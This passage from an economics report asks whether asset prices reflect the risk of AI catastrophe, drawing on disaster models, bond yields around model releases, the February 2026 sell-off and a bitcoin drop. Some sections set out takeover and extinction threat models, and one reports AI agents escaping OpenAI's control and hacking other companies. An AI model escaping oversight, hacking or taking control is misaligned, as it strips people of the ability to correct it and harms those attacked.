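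A catastrophe that fails these tests can still move prices. In Barro's model, fear of extinction raises interest rates and lowers share prices. Greater impatience does the same, so an analyst could not tell which had caused the changes.

The table applies the tests to eight cases. Its last three columns show how prices would move as fear of the event grew, before anything had happened. They assume ψ is above 1, so fear of a survivable disaster lowers share prices.

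| Catastrophe | Could markets price it? | Nearest parallel | Risk-free rate | Equity premium | Stock prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on payments or power | Partly | Euro payment system outage, 2025 | Slightly down | Slightly up | Slightly down |
| Depression or financial crash | Yes | Great Depression | Down | Up | Down |
| Pandemic | Partly | Influenza, 1918–1919 | Down if survivors are poorer | Slightly up | Slightly down |
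| Great-power war | Partly | The two world wars | Either way | Up, but less if bills may default | Down |
| Ruin of one country | Yes, from abroad | China, 1949 | Up on local bills, steady elsewhere | Up for local investors | Down in that country |
| Seizure of power with expropriation | Partly | Russia, 1917 | Down if bills are safe, up if not | Up if bills are safe, otherwise steady | Down |
| Gradual loss of human control | No | None close | Up, because of growth | Little change | Probably up |
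| Extinction | No | None | Up | No change | Down |

### Disasters that leave markets working

AI could make cyberattacks on the financial system larger by finding software flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Banks use the same cloud services, operating systems and payment networks, so one flaw in software they share could let attackers into many banks at once and stop payments, trading and clearing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the main danger is speed and scale, not new kinds of attack. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic withheld from public release in April 2026, found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser.

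Most attacks would still be too small to affect the market as a whole. In a May–June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. But $100 billion is about half a percent of what American households consume in a year. With risk aversion of γ = 3, a loss of that size makes a unit of consumption worth only 1.5 percent more.

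The same problem affects a more alarming set of forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts. According to MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey's definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output.

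An attack large enough to matter might also destroy the means of payment. If banks restored their records within a week, debtors would pay late but in full. But if ownership records were permanently lost, people who had insured against a crash would have as much trouble collecting as everyone else. The table therefore lists this case as only partly priceable.

Markets could price a depression most easily, because courts and exchanges kept working through the 1930s and American bills gained value. AI could cause a depression by succeeding too fast, if firms replaced office workers, who then spent less, and weaker sales pushed firms to cut costs by replacing more workers. It could also cause one by disappointing investors, so that spending on data centres collapsed and lenders failed. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, doubts that such a collapse would do severe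 damage to the economy, because the resources now going into AI would be used elsewhere. That is a good argument about the long run, but workers and factories sat idle for years during the Great Depression.

The first kind of depression might not frighten shareholders. One expert whom MIT quotes warns that AI may destroy jobs in some sectors while making its owners richer. If the people who hold most of the shares expected to gain, an extra unit of consumption would be worth less to them in that event. Stocks could then do well in a slump that hurt everyone else, and fear of it would not raise the equity premium.

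A pandemic is harder to classify, because the influenza of 1918–1919 killed millions without making survivors much poorer. AI could raise the risk by helping people make dangerous pathogens that they lack the skills to make alone. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes a forecasting study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert thought certain advances in AI would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. Safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring that chance almost back to 0.3 percent.

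An epidemic with 100,000 deaths worldwide need not have any visible effect on consumption. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one in ten of the additional epidemics would cut consumption by a fifth. Their yearly probability is then a tenth of 1.2 percent, or 0.12 percent. At γ = 3, a unit of consumption would be worth 1 ÷ 0.8³, or 1.95 times as much as before. If bills always pay in full, the formulas give

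change in the risk-free rate = −0.12 × 0.95 = −0.11 points

change in the equity premium = 0.12 × 0.2 × 0.95 = +0.02 points

These changes would be too small to notice. Even if every additional epidemic were that severe, the rate would fall by 1.1 points and the premium would rise by only 0.23 points. Markets could in principle price such a pandemic, but an analyst would have little chance of detecting it in average returns.

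The risk of ruin is easiest to infer from market prices when the ruin would be confined to one country and foreigners trade claims on that country. Poorer countries rely on much of the same software as rich ones but, according to Adrian and colleagues, often have weaker defences and install patches later. A cyberattack that rich countries stopped could therefore wreck the banks and public finances of a country that responded more slowly.

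If an AI-enabled attack hit only one country, foreign investors with money spread around the world would lose little. A unit of consumption would be worth about the same to them afterwards, so the risk-neutral probability would be close to the real one, and the analyst would not have to guess their risk aversion, γ. Suppose the country's one-year dollar bonds yield 2 percentage points more than American ones and would pay nothing after an attack. Investors would then be putting the chance of default, from all causes, at roughly 2 percent. This method fails if the attack would probably spread, because foreign investors would then be poorer too.

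### War and the seizure of power

Competition may push armies to let machines make decisions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes this pressure as perhaps strongest in the military, where AI already helps identify targets and steer drones. If one country's system mistook an exercise for an attack and a rival's system responded within minutes, two great powers could be at war before their leaders had checked the evidence.

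Investors could reasonably fear surviving such a war but being poorer. But war closed the St Petersburg exchange in July 1914, and in both world wars inflation ruined the owners of bills in many countries. A nuclear war might leave nobody alive to collect on any investment. Fear of being poorer would push the interest rate down, while fear of inflation or death would push it up, so a steady rate would not show that investors were calm. The equity premium would be somewhat more informative, since it should rise as long as investors expected bills to hold up better than stocks.

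A small group could also use AI to take control of a government. If AI progressed rapidly, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more democracies to do so argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. But authoritarian rule does not necessarily mean expropriation. The survey counts China and Russia as authoritarian, and both have stock exchanges.

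If the new rulers did confiscate property, the effect on prices would depend on which claims they honoured. Suppose there is a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a takeover in which shareholders lose all their shares and half their consumption. At γ = 3, an extra unit of consumption would then be worth eight times its usual value, or seven times that value more than usual. The premium is the yearly probability of a takeover, times the extra share of value that stocks lose compared with bills, times seven.

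| Treatment of government bills | Effect on the yield that bills promise, in points | Effect on the equity premium, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers pay in full | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Rulers pay half | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| Rulers pay nothing | +0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, investors fear the takeover as much as in the first, and it would make them just as poor, but neither stocks nor bills would help them. Their fear might instead show up in the prices of gold or assets in countries beyond the new rulers' reach. If the group would control every country, the fear could show up only in the prices of gold and other things that people could hide.

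### Loss of control and extinction

People could lose control of the economy without any attack or revolt. Growiec and Prettner describe how each firm can cut costs by leaving more decisions to AI, while firms that insist on slower human judgement lose business. Eventually, people no longer make the important decisions, and Growiec and Prettner expect that people could not regain control.

Markets might do very well in the meantime. Growiec and Prettner suggest that once machines could do all human work, output growth could rise towards the growth rate of computing power, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. Investors would expect to be richer, and no traded asset has a payout triggered by humans losing authority. With ψ = 2, ten additional percentage points of growth would raise the interest rate by about five points, and share prices would probably rise too. An analyst would see a boom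 whether or not investors also worried about this loss of authority.

The boom could still end in confiscation or death for investors. If they expected either, prices would respond to the expected confiscation or death, as in the other cases, but not to the loss of control itself.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) restates the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In one mechanism, described by Growiec and Prettner, an AI whose goals differ from ours could come into conflict with humans over energy and raw materials, even without hatred or consciousness. Extinction might follow at once, or years later, when the AI gained a new ability or learned something that changed its plans.

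Investors may give extinction some weight, but it meets none of the other conditions for being priced. Prices would have more opportunity to react if extinction were delayed, because people might see it coming while exchanges were still open.

### Should people who fear AI bet against the market?

The economist Tyler Cowen has repeatedly challenged people who fear an AI catastrophe to short the market, that is, to bet that share prices will fall. His Marginal Revolution blog post *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) discusses effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good by careful reasoning. Many of them worry about AI and master other subjects quickly, but Cowen wrote that he had never met one who understood finance equally well, or heard one offer to study how to short the market.

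Cowen's latest version of the advice, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), is to spend 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on puts with exercise prices far below the market and keep the rest of one's money in ordinary investments. If the catastrophe never comes, the buyer loses only the cost of the puts, as with an insurance premium, whereas someone who sells borrowed shares can lose any amount if prices rise.

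Nobody can collect on a bet after the world ends, but Cowen argues that prices would fall before then, when people recognised the danger. In Barro's 2005 model, which supports this part of the argument, share prices fall by about a fifth when investors come to see a 1 percent yearly chance of a terminal event. Anyone who shorted shares before that change of mind and closed the position soon after would make money.

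The writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, objects to short positions for a different reason. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea, but sees some risk that it will kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Yglesias similarly reports that most investment advice from people worried about AI safety has been bullish. They believe AI will transform the economy and that this might lead to extinction, and the first belief matters more to an investor. By that reasoning, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

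Chivers is right if the only possibilities are a boom and a sudden end. The table shows what happens in each of the eight cases.

| Catastrophe | Would a short position pay? | Deadline for closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on payments or power | A little, if trading resumes | Soon after markets reopen |
| Depression or financial crash | Yes | Before prices recover |
| Pandemic | Yes, if it cuts profits | Before prices recover |
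| Great-power war | Yes, at first | Before exchanges close or inflation destroys the proceeds |
| Ruin of one country | Yes, if a foreign market trades its shares | Before foreigners lose access |
| Seizure of power with expropriation | Only if prices fall beforehand | Before the takeover, with time to move the money |
| Gradual loss of human control | Probably not | None, since prices may keep rising |
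| Extinction | Only if other investors take fright first | While there is still time to spend the money |

Cowen's advice therefore suits people who fear a depression, a war or a damaging pandemic. It suits people who fear extinction only if a market panic would come first.

#### Would there be a warning?

Cowen thinks that many, perhaps almost all, bad scenarios include stages of "great worry and catastrophe" at which the owner of a put could cash in. Some people object that AI systems would already control all infrastructure before anyone began to worry. Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) replies that these people are already worried, so it would be odd if nobody else noticed the danger as cyberattacks and other problems multiplied.

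Some warnings have already appeared, but such warnings may reach investors late and incomplete. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control onto the internet in the spring of 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. They add that OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July, and that the public learned only in August how serious the events had been.

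Past market failures partly support Cowen's argument. In Jorion and Goetzmann's data, markets that closed for good fell by 27 percent in the year before trading stopped. The owner of a put with an exercise price 40 percent below the starting level could have sold it at a profit during such a fall, but would have received nothing by holding it until it expired. Shares in the Shanghai companies also fell steeply before their exchange closed, but they doubled first, which would have ruined a short seller.

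#### Is the insurance worth its price?

Suppose an investor sees a 0.5 percent yearly chance that AI will halve both share prices and consumption, and a 1.5 percent chance of sudden extinction. Other investors put the yearly chance of the crash at 0.25 percent. If nothing else could cause such a fall, a put that pays 10 in the crash costs 0.0025 × 8 × 10 = 0.20 at γ = 3.

This buyer expects an average payout of 0.05 and so loses three-quarters of the cost on average, but the put can still be worth buying as insurance. If the crash would halve the buyer's own consumption, each unit paid out would be worth eight times as much to them, and the put would be worth about 0.40, twice what it costs. Extinction adds nothing to this value. The put is a good purchase only because the buyer thinks the survivable crash is twice as likely as other investors do.

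Insuring against a panic about approaching extinction is less attractive. The put is expensive because it normally pays out when people are poor, but news that the world may soon end does not in itself make anyone poorer, and it gives people a reason to spend their savings. An extra unit of money would then be worth about as much as usual, or less. At a price of 0.20, the buyer would need to think the panic had at least a 2 percent chance of happening each year, eight times the chance other investors give the crash.

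Whether buying puts is profitable also depends on when the crash comes. Cowen says that buyers do not need ten-year options because they can keep buying shorter ones. But each new option costs money. In the two-state example, with a 2 percent chance of disaster, a put that pays 10 costs 1.6 a year. Anyone who bought one every year would have spent more than the payout if the crash came in the seventh year or later. The puts could still be worthwhile as insurance, since the money would arrive when it was most needed.

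Cowen also notes that someone who bought puts out of savings and then died in a sudden catastrophe would not have lowered their consumption. The same is true of someone who left the money in shares, so this gives no reason to prefer the puts.

#### Saving less instead

*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), which reproduces part of a post from the blog Model Thinking, models an investor who chooses how much to consume now and how to divide the rest among a safe bond, a risky AI stock and a risky stock in other companies. A greater fear of doom makes the investor value the future less and so consume more today, but it does not change how the savings are divided.

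The result depends on the assumption that each stock's average return and risk never change. That rules out a fall in prices when other investors become frightened, which is the event Cowen wants people to bet on. But the conclusion is sound for someone who expects extinction without a panic beforehand, and it agrees with Barro's model, in which a terminal risk acts like impatience. Lower retirement contributions would be better evidence of that belief than a short position.

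### Do investors pay attention?

Economists could accept all four tests and still disagree about whether investors give AI catastrophe any weight. Professional investors have good reason to do so, because they gain a lot from noticing a danger before their competitors and warnings about AI are easy to find. But a fund manager whose clients judge results every year has little reason to prepare for an unprecedented event that may be ten years away.

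Investors may also have different beliefs from experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the general public put the chance of the AI-driven event at 35 percent, while experts put it at 62 percent. If investors think like the public, prices will reflect a smaller risk than experts estimate.

Cowen tests pessimistic predictions against market prices and finds "basically" no support for them. A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2023), an investment site, likewise argued that prices did not reflect the risk of doom, since risk premiums were not especially high. This is reasonable evidence that investors do not widely fear an AI-caused depression, but it is not evidence about extinction, because investors would not demand a higher equity premium for extinction risk even if they were certain it was large.

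If investors ignore the danger altogether, market prices are not a good test of the pessimists' view, even for survivable disasters. When people say that markets are bad at pricing distant risks, Cowen tells them to buy more puts. That advice makes sense, because insurance against a danger that investors overlook should be cheap. But if puts are cheap for that reason, calm prices are not evidence against the danger.

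### One technology, several kinds of risk

Even if investors were attentive, prices would be hard to interpret because the same AI system could cause a survivable disaster or a terminal one. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave AI a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and a 1 percent chance if it progresses slowly. Spread evenly over the years, these chances are about 0.2 percent and 0.04 percent a year.

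These forecasts include extinction, since it would also kill more than a tenth of humanity. The table shows several ways of dividing the 0.2 percent between extinction and survivable catastrophes. For illustration, it assumes that survivable catastrophes halve consumption, that bills still pay in full afterwards, and that γ is 3.

| Share of the risk that is extinction | Effect on the risk-free rate, in points | Effect on the equity premium, in points |
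|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 | +0.7 |
| Half | −0.6 | +0.35 |
| Seven-eighths | 0 | +0.09 |
| All | +0.2 | 0 |

The same forecast can therefore lower interest rates, raise them or leave them unchanged. If seven-eighths of the risk is extinction, investors could fully believe the experts and the interest rate would still not change, while the premium would rise too little to measure.

Many surveys do not separate extinction from catastrophes that people would survive. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Permanently disempowered people might still be alive, and might even own shares, so the answer combines outcomes that would affect prices differently.

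News about AI makes the problem worse. If a company announces a much more capable system, investors may at once expect faster growth, a greater chance of a depression or war, and a greater chance of extinction. Higher expected growth and extinction risk raise interest rates, while the risk of survivable disasters lowers them. The equity premium would better distinguish survivable disasters from the other two, because in Barro's model neither expected growth nor extinction risk affects it. But nobody can observe the premium on a given day, and average returns are too imprecise to show the change later.

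## Have markets priced any AI catastrophe so far?

News about AI has moved share prices, government bond yields and the price of bitcoin. Investors have clearly marked down particular companies and assets that AI could damage. It is much less clear that they demand compensation for the risk of an AI catastrophe, because changes in expected profits, government policy or the distribution of wealth could produce the same prices.

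### AI shares as insurance

In Barro's disasters, the economy shrinks and share prices fall with it. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by Federal Reserve Board economist Andrew Chen, models a disaster in which the economy grows but most people become poorer. Chen calls this a negative singularity, a sudden leap in AI productivity that displaces the typical investor's labour income and consumption.

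The model has two groups of people. Households set the prices of shares listed on the stock exchange. AI owners hold private AI capital, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies, which households cannot buy. Each year there is a small probability of a singularity, which has these effects in the baseline calibration:

- Total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the households' share of it halves. They end up with 1.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent, of what they had before.
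- AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent, so their dividends become 3.2 times as large.
- Other companies' share of dividends falls from 85 to 68 percent, but because the economy has grown, their dividends still rise by a fifth.

With risk aversion of γ = 4, a 25 percent fall in consumption makes an extra unit of consumption worth about 3.2 times as much to a household. AI shares pay their largest dividends when households most need the money, so they act as insurance. The insurance is only partial, because households still lose 25 percent after counting what they earn on their shares. Every household wants more AI shares, but the supply is fixed, so they bid up the price.

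The table shows some price-dividend ratios from Chen's model. Without any risk of a singularity, both kinds of share would sell for about 9.5 times their yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that cause extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | None | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.8% | None | 21.2 | 12.3 |
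| 1.0% | None | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

These are exact solutions of the model. Chen also gives a simple formula, but it is only approximate for AI shares because it assumes that every later singularity would also multiply their dividends by 3.2. The second would multiply them by about 2.1, since AI companies would already be paying a third of all dividends. At a 1 percent yearly chance and no extinction, the formula gives a ratio of about 76, while the exact solution is 26.5.

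Extinction risk shrinks the premium because nobody can collect the insurance if everyone dies. It also makes the premium harder to interpret, because a 1 percent chance of a singularity, with a one-in-five chance that it kills everyone, gives almost the same prices as a 0.8 percent chance of a singularity with no extinction risk.

The premium depends on households being unable to buy the private capital. If they could buy it, they would share in the 50 percent growth, and after a singularity an extra unit of consumption would be worth about a fifth of its usual value. Both kinds of share would then sell for about 9 times dividends.

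Government transfers could have a similar effect. In a more extreme version of the model, total consumption grows tenfold but households' share of it falls to a twentieth of its original level, so their consumption halves. AI shares are then so valuable as insurance that the model has no finite price for them. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners would instead leave households with 3.5 times their original consumption, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the revenue. Investors who expected such a tax would have less reason to pay extra for AI shares, so a small premium would not show that they thought a singularity unlikely.

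AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen gave them an outline of a page and a half and 25 tests, let them revise the draft repeatedly, and corrected a few errors by hand. Chen lists the remaining faults in the preface. The agents missed several relevant papers and set consumption after extinction to zero, when it is better left undefined. A proposition about when households would block AI development is wrong as written because of a mistake in Chen's outline. None of these faults changes the prices in the table, which follow from the model's assumptions.

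#### Fear or expected profits?

AI shares could also be expensive because investors expect AI companies to earn a lot. In the row with a 1 percent chance and no extinction, investors value other companies as if they expected dividends to grow by 2 percent a year and required a return of about 9.7 percent. With the same required return and no fear of a singularity, they would pay 26.5 times dividends for a company whose dividends they expected to grow by 5.7 percent a year. Less than 4 percentage points of extra growth would therefore justify the whole premium, although that growth would have to last forever.

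Chen's evidence is consistent with the hedging explanation but does not favor it over the other one. The Nasdaq, which contains many technology companies, has risen roughly 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But Chen acknowledges that the Nasdaq is broader than AI, that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies, and that part of the difference comes from earnings growth.

The two explanations imply different later returns. Investors who buy AI shares as insurance accept a lower average return, counting the years with a singularity. Investors who expect high profits want the usual return for the risk. But even a few decades of returns would be too noisy to show which explanation is right. A more practical test is whether AI shares rise on news that makes most investors fear for their own incomes.

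### Why real interest rates could go either way

Government bonds do not depend on AI companies' profits, so economists have also looked for beliefs about AI in interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) consider two outcomes, one in which AI raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year and one in which it causes human extinction. Expecting either outcome should raise long-term real interest rates, because it gives people less reason to save.

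They supported the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Over horizons of 10 to 20 years, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. They found similar results in 89 countries using surveys of expected inflation. The four-country comparison has few independent observations because the long periods overlap, and none of the four countries grew at anything like 30 percent.

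In the original online version of the argument, Chow and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the low real interest rates they saw. Either markets were right that transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or they were badly underestimating how soon it would come. If markets were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

A third possibility is that investors expect transformative AI and also expect to lose from it. The table uses the disaster formulas from earlier in this report, with γ = 4, to show how different beliefs would change the risk-free rate.

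| Belief about AI | Effect on the risk-free rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Economic growth will be 1 point a year faster | +4.0 |
| 1% yearly chance of extinction | +1.0 |
| 1% yearly chance of Chen's singularity, none fatal | −2.2 |
| 1% yearly chance of Chen's singularity, a fifth of them fatal | −1.5 |
| 1% yearly chance that consumption halves | −15.0 |

In the third row, the feared event would raise total output by half but make bond buyers poorer, so fear of it lowers the interest rate. Interest rates could therefore barely move even if investors held strong beliefs about AI, as long as hopes of growth and fear of displacement roughly offset each other.

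The economist Caleb Maresca reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model of different kinds of household. In his baseline, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero and the equity premium rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his abstract.

The result depends heavily on who gets the gains. A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that interest rates would rise substantially before the technology arrived. In that model, each household's share of the machines' labour depends on its wealth when the machines are invented. Two models by the same economist thus predict opposite movements in interest rates, which is a good reason not to treat the level of rates as a forecast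 of AI.

### Bond yields around AI releases

A change in bond yields just after AI news is easier to interpret than their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields changed when AI companies released new models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model. It includes ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS, which are Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation.

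They measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, then did the same with 30 days on each side. Many of these periods overlap because 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025, so they used a regression to divide each day's movement among the releases near it. They then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance alone would produce changes as large.

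Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a model's release. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the model.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad. They used Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, to see whether the expected arrival date of general AI moved earlier or later around each release. The table shows how likely changes as large as those observed would be if the releases had no effect, corrected for testing many maturities at once.

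| Releases | 15 days on each side | 30 days on each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 dates on which forecasters expected AI sooner | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 dates on which forecasters expected AI later | 98% | 74% |

So the declines came mostly around releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner. The pattern remained after controls for economic news, market volatility and the tone of press coverage. But the sample is small, and removing certain sets of two or three releases makes the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. A second test, which shifts the whole series of yields in time instead of drawing random dates, gives weaker results for the longer period. The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

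The 2025 version of the paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall when companies release closed models but rise when a company releases a model that anyone can download. An explanation of the falling yields should also explain this difference.

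#### Which beliefs could lower yields?

Yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues argue that they should rise when investors learn that transformative AI is closer. In a simple model with one representative household and γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that to explain the fall, each release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

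Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability. The second figure is hard to believe. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to put the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance at 2.93 percent or more in November 2022, and then steadily lowered that estimate as AI improved.

Andrews and Farboodi also test this explanation directly. A change in extinction risk should not affect the price ratio between two claims that pay on the same date. But around the releases, long-term Treasury bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS that matured on the same date, so a change in extinction risk cannot be the whole explanation.

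Much smaller changes in belief could lower interest rates if investors fear a survivable disaster. If γ is 3 and the disaster would halve consumption, a rise of only 0.014 percentage points in its yearly probability lowers the risk-free rate by 0.1 percentage points. For Chen's singularity, with γ at 4, the same fall requires a rise of about 0.05 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty played little part, but their calculation assumes that consumption follows a distribution in which rare disasters practically never happen, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

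Share prices, however, don't support the idea that the releases made investors more afraid of a depression. Greater fear should have lowered share prices, but the S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI companies use, mostly moved no more around the releases than chance would suggest. Higher expected profits might have offset the effect of greater fear, but share prices would also have stayed flat if neither fear nor expected profits had changed.

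Other explanations involve no catastrophe. One is that AI makes rich households richer, and they save much of what they gain, so more money goes into bonds. Another is that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post by economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, calculates that a tenth of a percentage point of extra productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the debt's fundamental value. If markets fully priced this in, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds would fall by about 0.7 percentage points.

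The effect proposed by the tax explanation works in the right direction and is large enough. But if investors had come to see the government as less likely to default, the price of insurance against its default should have fallen, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price. There is no comparable evidence against the savings explanation, but nobody has tested it directly on these dates.

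The bond evidence supports Andrews and Farboodi's main conclusion that investors take the economic effects of AI seriously, but it does not show whether investors expect those effects to be good or bad.

### The sell-off of February 2026

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It described a scenario in which AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers so quickly that consumer spending collapses. Fortune (2026) reports that in this scenario unemployment rises above 10 percent, well-paid borrowers default on their mortgages and the stock market falls by 38 percent. Markets can price a survivable disaster like this one. The financial news service Newsquawk noted that Citrini did not consider the scenario the most likely outcome.

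The next day the S&P 500 fell by 1 percent. Some of the companies most exposed to AI competition fell much further.

| | Change on 23 February | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.0% | Tariffs and fear of AI |
| IBM | −13.1% | An announcement by Anthropic |
| CrowdStrike (computer security) | −9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| AppLovin (software) | −9.1% | AI rivals that could take its customers |
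| Blue Owl Capital (lending) | −3.4% | Its loans to software companies |

The essay was at most one of several causes. Over the weekend President Trump had announced that a new tariff on imports would be 15 percent instead of 10. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) put the tariffs first in explaining the fall, while *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (Alarcon, 2026) gave both reasons. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the week's dip perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

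Investors were already selling companies that AI might hurt before the essay appeared. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent on 12 February during another such sell-off. The index fell less after the essay.

Even if the essay had caused the whole fall on 23 February, the change in belief would have been small. Suppose Citrini's crisis would leave share prices 38 percent lower than otherwise. A 1 percent fall then corresponds to a rise of 2.6 percentage points in the risk-neutral probability of the crisis. The real probability would have risen by less, because people would be poorer in the crisis. The tariffs presumably account for part of the 1 percent fall, so 2.6 points is an upper limit.

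#### Lower profits or a disaster premium?

A share's price can fall because investors expect lower profits or because they want a higher return. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of 5 next year, investors expect its dividends to grow by 2 percent a year, and they want a return of 7 percent. The share is worth 5 ÷ (0.07 − 0.02), or 100. If investors learn that a rival will permanently take 9 percent of the company's profits, the price falls to 91, and buyers can still expect to earn 7 percent. If expected profits stay the same but investors become more afraid of a depression and want 7.5 percent, the price also falls to 91, but buyers can now expect to earn 7.5 percent. The extra half a percentage point is a disaster premium.

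Most of what happened on 23 February looks like the first case. IBM and CrowdStrike fell about ten times as much as the market after news about products that might compete with theirs. Such competition moves profits to other companies or to customers without making investors as a whole much poorer.

Gold rose, and the ten-year Treasury yield slipped from 4.08 to 4.03 percent. Both moves are consistent with wider fear, but the tariffs could also explain them. On the same day, a Federal Reserve governor who had wanted a rate cut in January called a cut in March a "coin flip".

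The fear did not spread far. S&P Global (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 0.9 percent over February and that seven of its 11 sectors rose. Shares in companies that sell non-essential goods and services did worst, falling 5.4 percent. Investors' fear of a slump in spending could explain that, but tariffs would also have hurt these companies.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm accused Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics. This disagreement is a reason for caution in interpreting the fall, because investors who believed Citrini may have sold to others who thought the scenario absurd, and the price reflects a mixture of their views.

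### Bitcoin in December 2026

Bitcoin's owners use cryptography to prove that their coins are theirs, so anyone who could break it could steal the coins. In the first week of December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged faster adoption of newer encryption because of advances in AI. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that by early Saturday 5 December, bitcoin had fallen to about half its 4 November price.

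Later that day, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected systems and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin rose after the announcement, from an earlier low of about $41,400 to $44,600, according to CoinDesk figures cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026). By 7 December the price was around $46,500, according to *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026).

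The crash began before the companies' confirmation, as investors reacted to the government's warning and to rumours. One rumour, which OpenAI researchers denied, was that the company could make ordinary computers as good as quantum computers at the relevant mathematics. The confirmation seems to have ruled out some of the worst possibilities.

This is the clearest case so far of a market pricing harm from AI. The feared loss was specific, it would hit one kind of asset much harder than others, and sellers could move into dollars, which they expected to keep their value. Bitcoin fell about 25 percent over the week, and an index of 20 cryptocurrencies fell about 22 percent.

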